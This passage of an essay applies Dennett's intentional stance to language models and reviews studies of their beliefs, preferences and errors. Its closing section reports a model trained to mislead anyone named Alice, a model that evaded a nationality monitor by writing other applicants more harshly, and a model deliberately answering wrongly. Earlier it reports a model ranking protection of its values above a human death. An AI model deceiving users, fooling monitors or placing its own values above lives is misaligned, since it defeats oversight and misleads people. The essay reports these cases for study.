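An interpreter first has to decide what she is attributing beliefs to. It could be the trained network, which stays the same while it answers many people at once. It could be a single conversation, meaning the network together with the text exchanged so far. Or it could be the character that the replies portray, which is usually the assistant but can be another character, such as a pirate, if the user requests it. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses this question in his 2025 paper "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models". The choice affects what counts as evidence, because the replies one user gets are a good guide to what another will get if the belief belongs to the network, but may not be if it belongs to the conversation.

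Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recommends thinking of a language model's replies as role play. In 2023 he, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a game of twenty questions in which the model is asked to think of an object for the user to guess. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its earlier answers. But if the user has the model generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits them equally well. A person would have had one object in mind throughout. An interpreter who assumed the same of the model would be wrong, although she could still correctly predict that its answers would be consistent with each other.

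*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini models dropped some characters easily and others only with difficulty. One prompt, from a set of honesty tests called MASK, tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own ramrod posture before assuring the President that all was well. After MASK prompts, Gemini almost always dropped the role when the user told it to stop role-playing. But when a prompt simply stated that it was Qwen, a Chinese company's model, it was very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

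In the first case, an interpreter does best to suppose that the model believes the scene is fiction and is playing along, since this predicts both the lie and the quick return to normal. In the second, she can predict nearly everything the model says about itself by supposing that it believes it is Qwen, which is how Smith and his colleagues understand the case. The difference appears only when somebody interrupts, much as Block's chess cheat was exposed only when one of the grandmasters left.

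### One belief behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports the most direct test of Dennett's idea so far. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief, could account for the model's answers to sixteen prompts about the same case.

They used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's details, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would score higher. Three of the sixteen prompts asked how likely the unknown fact was, either as a number or as one of five options. The other thirteen asked for a decision,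 such as whether to screen the patient.

Twelve of these decisions came in groups of three that are equivalent for an agent who cares only about the average result. A prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is at least 20 per cent, or offer a bet that wins four points or loses one, or state that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a model believes that a patient has a 25 per cent chance of kidney disease. The table shows what it should do, and how often it would do it if its choices were somewhat noisy:

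| Act if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet | A missed case is as bad as | Right choice | Chance that a noisy agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | win 2 or lose 1 | 2 false alarms | don't act | 16% |
| 20% | win 4 or lose 1 | 4 false alarms | act | 76% |
| 10% | win 9 or lose 1 | 9 false alarms | act | 99% |
| 5% | win 19 or lose 1 | 19 false alarms | act | over 99.9% |

The last column uses a version of Smolin and Wilder's formula,

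log-odds of acting = *α* + *β* × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold),

with *α* set to 0 and *β* to 4 for illustration. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A larger *β* means less noise, and an *α* other than zero means a general leaning towards acting or not acting.

In their main test, Smolin and Wilder used one set of cases to estimate the two constants separately for each prompt. For new cases, they worked out the hidden number from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by how often two cases were ranked in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the hidden number explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation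 in the models' answers.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also treated equivalent prompts differently, often acting only at a higher probability if the prompt described a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. For those models, the formula estimated from two kinds of prompt correctly predicted most decisions on the third. It also predicted most decisions correctly when it was estimated in two areas and applied to the remaining one.

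Two further results suggest that the hidden number functions as a belief. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability also gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so an interpreter hardly needs the statistics. She can ask such a model how likely something is and expect its decisions to match.

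This is strong evidence that the intentional stance works on capable models, but it tests only part of Dennett's method. His interpreter uses a system's situation to work out what it ought to believe. Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's beliefs from its other answers, so they tested the step from belief to action. The prompts also supplied most of the desires by stating the payoffs. A simple formula that computed a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would pass the kidney test perfectly, just as a few beliefs are enough to predict everything a thermostat does. The result is impressive because the same network passes in three unrelated areas and nobody wrote such a formula for any of them.

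### How much belongs to the conversation

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a belief depends on the network and how much on a single conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write out their reasoning about a case without giving a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each of thirty cases, then asked for a probability five times after each piece.

The reasoning a model wrote before answering typically accounted for about half of the variation among its answers to the same case. In one run the model might reason its way to suspecting a Werewolf player, and in another it might reason its way out of the suspicion. If the belief belonged entirely to the network, this difference in reasoning should not have mattered. Answers from one run still helped to predict decisions in another, but they generally predicted decisions in the same run better.

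An interpreter can therefore treat what the model learned in training as common to all its conversations, but she should treat a new conclusion as belonging only to the conversation in which the model reached it. This resembles the case of the woman whom a machine copied in two cities. The copies start with the same beliefs, but each has to be interpreted by what happens to it afterwards.

### Missing desires

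Smith and colleagues take their account of belief from Dennett and explain why it is hard to apply to language models. As with the man under the tree, an interpreter can infer beliefs from actions only if she has some idea of the desires behind them. She can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out its beliefs from there. Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models, so both their beliefs and their desires are uncertain.

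They also point out that a model that only converses gives no clear evidence of its behavior apart from what it says. People show that they don't mean what they say by acting against it. A man who says the ice is safe but walks round the pond probably thinks it is thin. If a language model says the ice is safe in one conversation and thin in another, it does nothing that reveals which it believes. The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's experiment have the same weakness, since the model never screened a patient or lost a bet. Smith and his colleagues suggest studying models that write software or use other tools, because their actions could contradict what they say.

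### Do preferences hold?

Several groups have tried to identify language models' preferences by offering them choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as an asteroid hitting the Earth or receiving a kayak, and asked which they would prefer. They then looked for a utility function, which scores the outcomes so that the model tends to choose the one with the higher score.

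Larger models fitted such a function better. For the largest, fewer than one in a hundred sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when Mazeika and colleagues reworded the questions, translated them, relabelled the options or put the questions after long records of software work. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option over 60 per cent of the time.

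Some of the remaining inconsistency looks like indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. It therefore passed the test for indifference described earlier, in which a small bonus settles the choice. An interpreter who knows that GPT-4o picks the first option when it has no preference can predict even these choices, though she is then relying on a quirk of its design.

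From GPT-4o's choices between human lives, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries on a scale with a neutral option, it chose the neutral option every time. When they removed that option, it again favoured some countries over others. Its forced choices therefore did not predict its answers when it could choose a neutral option. Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. This often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

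Both studies used models from early 2025 or before. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five mostly newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the models to choose among fifty outcomes, either directly or as part of a task such as writing a news article, school essay or Reddit post. The broad order hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. The models ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two of the tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of about 2.5 from one task to another.

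Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences varied the most with the task, so greater capability did not make these preferences steadier. In a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions in a video script and in none in the other tasks. An interpreter can include the setting in her account, as she would for a person who is generous with friends and mean at work, but she can't assume that a precise ranking from one setting will hold in another.

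Choices over time provide similar evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, but they did not test whether the model's preference would reverse as the earlier payment approached. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports choices between sooner and later rewards for thirty models. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the question was framed differently, while others barely changed.

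### Several rankings in one network

Suppose a model has a single ranking and makes only random errors. If it picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking than either of the other pairs.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that seven models whose weights anyone can download broke this rule too often for random error to explain. In one test, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which of two people a runaway car should kill. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The pattern remained when Chawla and colleagues looked only at choices with the same wording and order.

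They suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Majority votes can form cycles in a similar way even when every voter is consistent, as Pettit's party showed. This account often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to need nearly five rankings for the car dilemmas, although the method is less reliable with that many. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the dilemmas but about three for judging jokes.

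These rankings aren't necessarily sets of values. Chawla and colleagues also asked which of two American cities has more people, and some models' answers also required several rankings, although only one ranking can be correct. The different rankings might come from different ways of guessing. An interpreter can use the rankings to estimate how often the model will choose the athlete, but she can't predict a particular choice unless she can tell which ranking the model will use. She has the same difficulty with a person divided into several agents.

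Preference cycles may have been rare in Mazeika's study because most of the outcomes were very different from one another. Nearly any ranking will put a kayak above an asteroid strike, for example. Close comparisons leave much more room for inconsistency, as they do in people. Asking for exact figures is also a demanding test of consistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of other people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

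### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A desire should affect more than answers to questions about it. Someone who wants to save tigers should, other things being equal, try harder in an essay contest if the prize money goes to tigers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in roughly this way.

The researchers first worked out each model's ranking of outcomes, which correctly predicted 94 per cent of further choices on average. They then asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told it that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was sometimes high in the model's own ranking and sometimes low. Other language models judged the pieces without being shown the promised outcome.

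| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| Strong request for effort, against none | 77% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 41% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. The models were not already working as hard as possible, since they did better when a prompt urged them to. An interpreter who treated the rankings as desires would have predicted further choices between outcomes very well but failed to predict the quality of the work.

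This shows that a ranking from forced choices is weak evidence of what a model will do when nobody is asking it to choose, but it doesn't show that the models had no desires. People don't always work harder for a cause they favour, and the models did write worse when success would fund something harmful. That could express a wish to avoid harm or a habit left over from training models to refuse harmful requests, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

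### Errors in longer tasks

A model that fails at a task may fail in the same way each time or in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by dividing a model's error into bias, which remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

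The calculation is simple for a program that must pass one test. If a model passes with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to 1 − *p*, which is how often it fails:

| How often it passes | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
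| Nine times in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

The errors of the model that passes nine times in ten are the most incoherent in the table, so knowing where it failed last time is little help in predicting where it will fail next. But an interpreter who expects it to pass will usually be right, so a high incoherence score doesn't mean that behaviour is hard to predict overall.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually at least thirty times on each question. The errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same science questions, longer attempts were much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. The same was true of software repairs. The effect therefore doesn't seem to be due only to harder questions taking more reasoning. Larger Qwen3 models made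 more consistent errors on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but a model acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably not be pursuing a stable wrong goal. This is a reason not to explain every failure by a hidden desire, but we can still attribute the ordinary desire to finish the task. Someone who wants to repair a program and makes a different slip each time also produces variable errors, and we can still predict most of what he does from his goal. These models date from 2025, and later ones may fail less often at the same tasks, but a lower failure rate alone would not make the remaining failures more consistent.

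### Where each stance does better

The intentional stance works best when a capable model has a clear task and the relevant facts are in front of it. An interpreter can then work out what would be sensible given those facts and the instructions, and she can check what the model believes by asking it for a probability. Over a longer conversation, she should rely on what the model has concluded in that conversation, not in others. Across conversations, she can count on its general knowledge and broad preferences, but she should expect its choices between closely matched options to change with the setting. On a long task, she can predict what the model will try to do much better than where it will go wrong. None of these experiments followed a single system for weeks, so they don't measure how long a system's aims last.

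The design stance is better than the intentional stance when training has tied a response to a cue. Smith and colleagues mention a model that developers had trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The rule about her name predicts the same answers as assuming that the model wants to mislead her, but doesn't lead anyone to expect lies that Alice would find more convincing.

In another of their examples, developers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised the model if its summaries mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been trying to fool the monitor, or training might have given it a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities. An interpreter could test this by telling the model that the monitor was gone. If the model had been trying to fool the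 monitor, it should start to mention nationality openly. If it had only learned a habit, its summaries should stay the same. Smith and his colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow.

The two stances can also work together. A user who claimed to be making a bioweapon asked Gemma 3 27B a question about viruses and demanded a single letter as the answer. The model often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a liar would have kept quiet about. Smith and his colleagues suggest that the model was caught between refusing a dangerous request and obeying the instruction about the format. An interpreter can describe these as conflicting desires, but she expects them because she knows what developers train such models to do.
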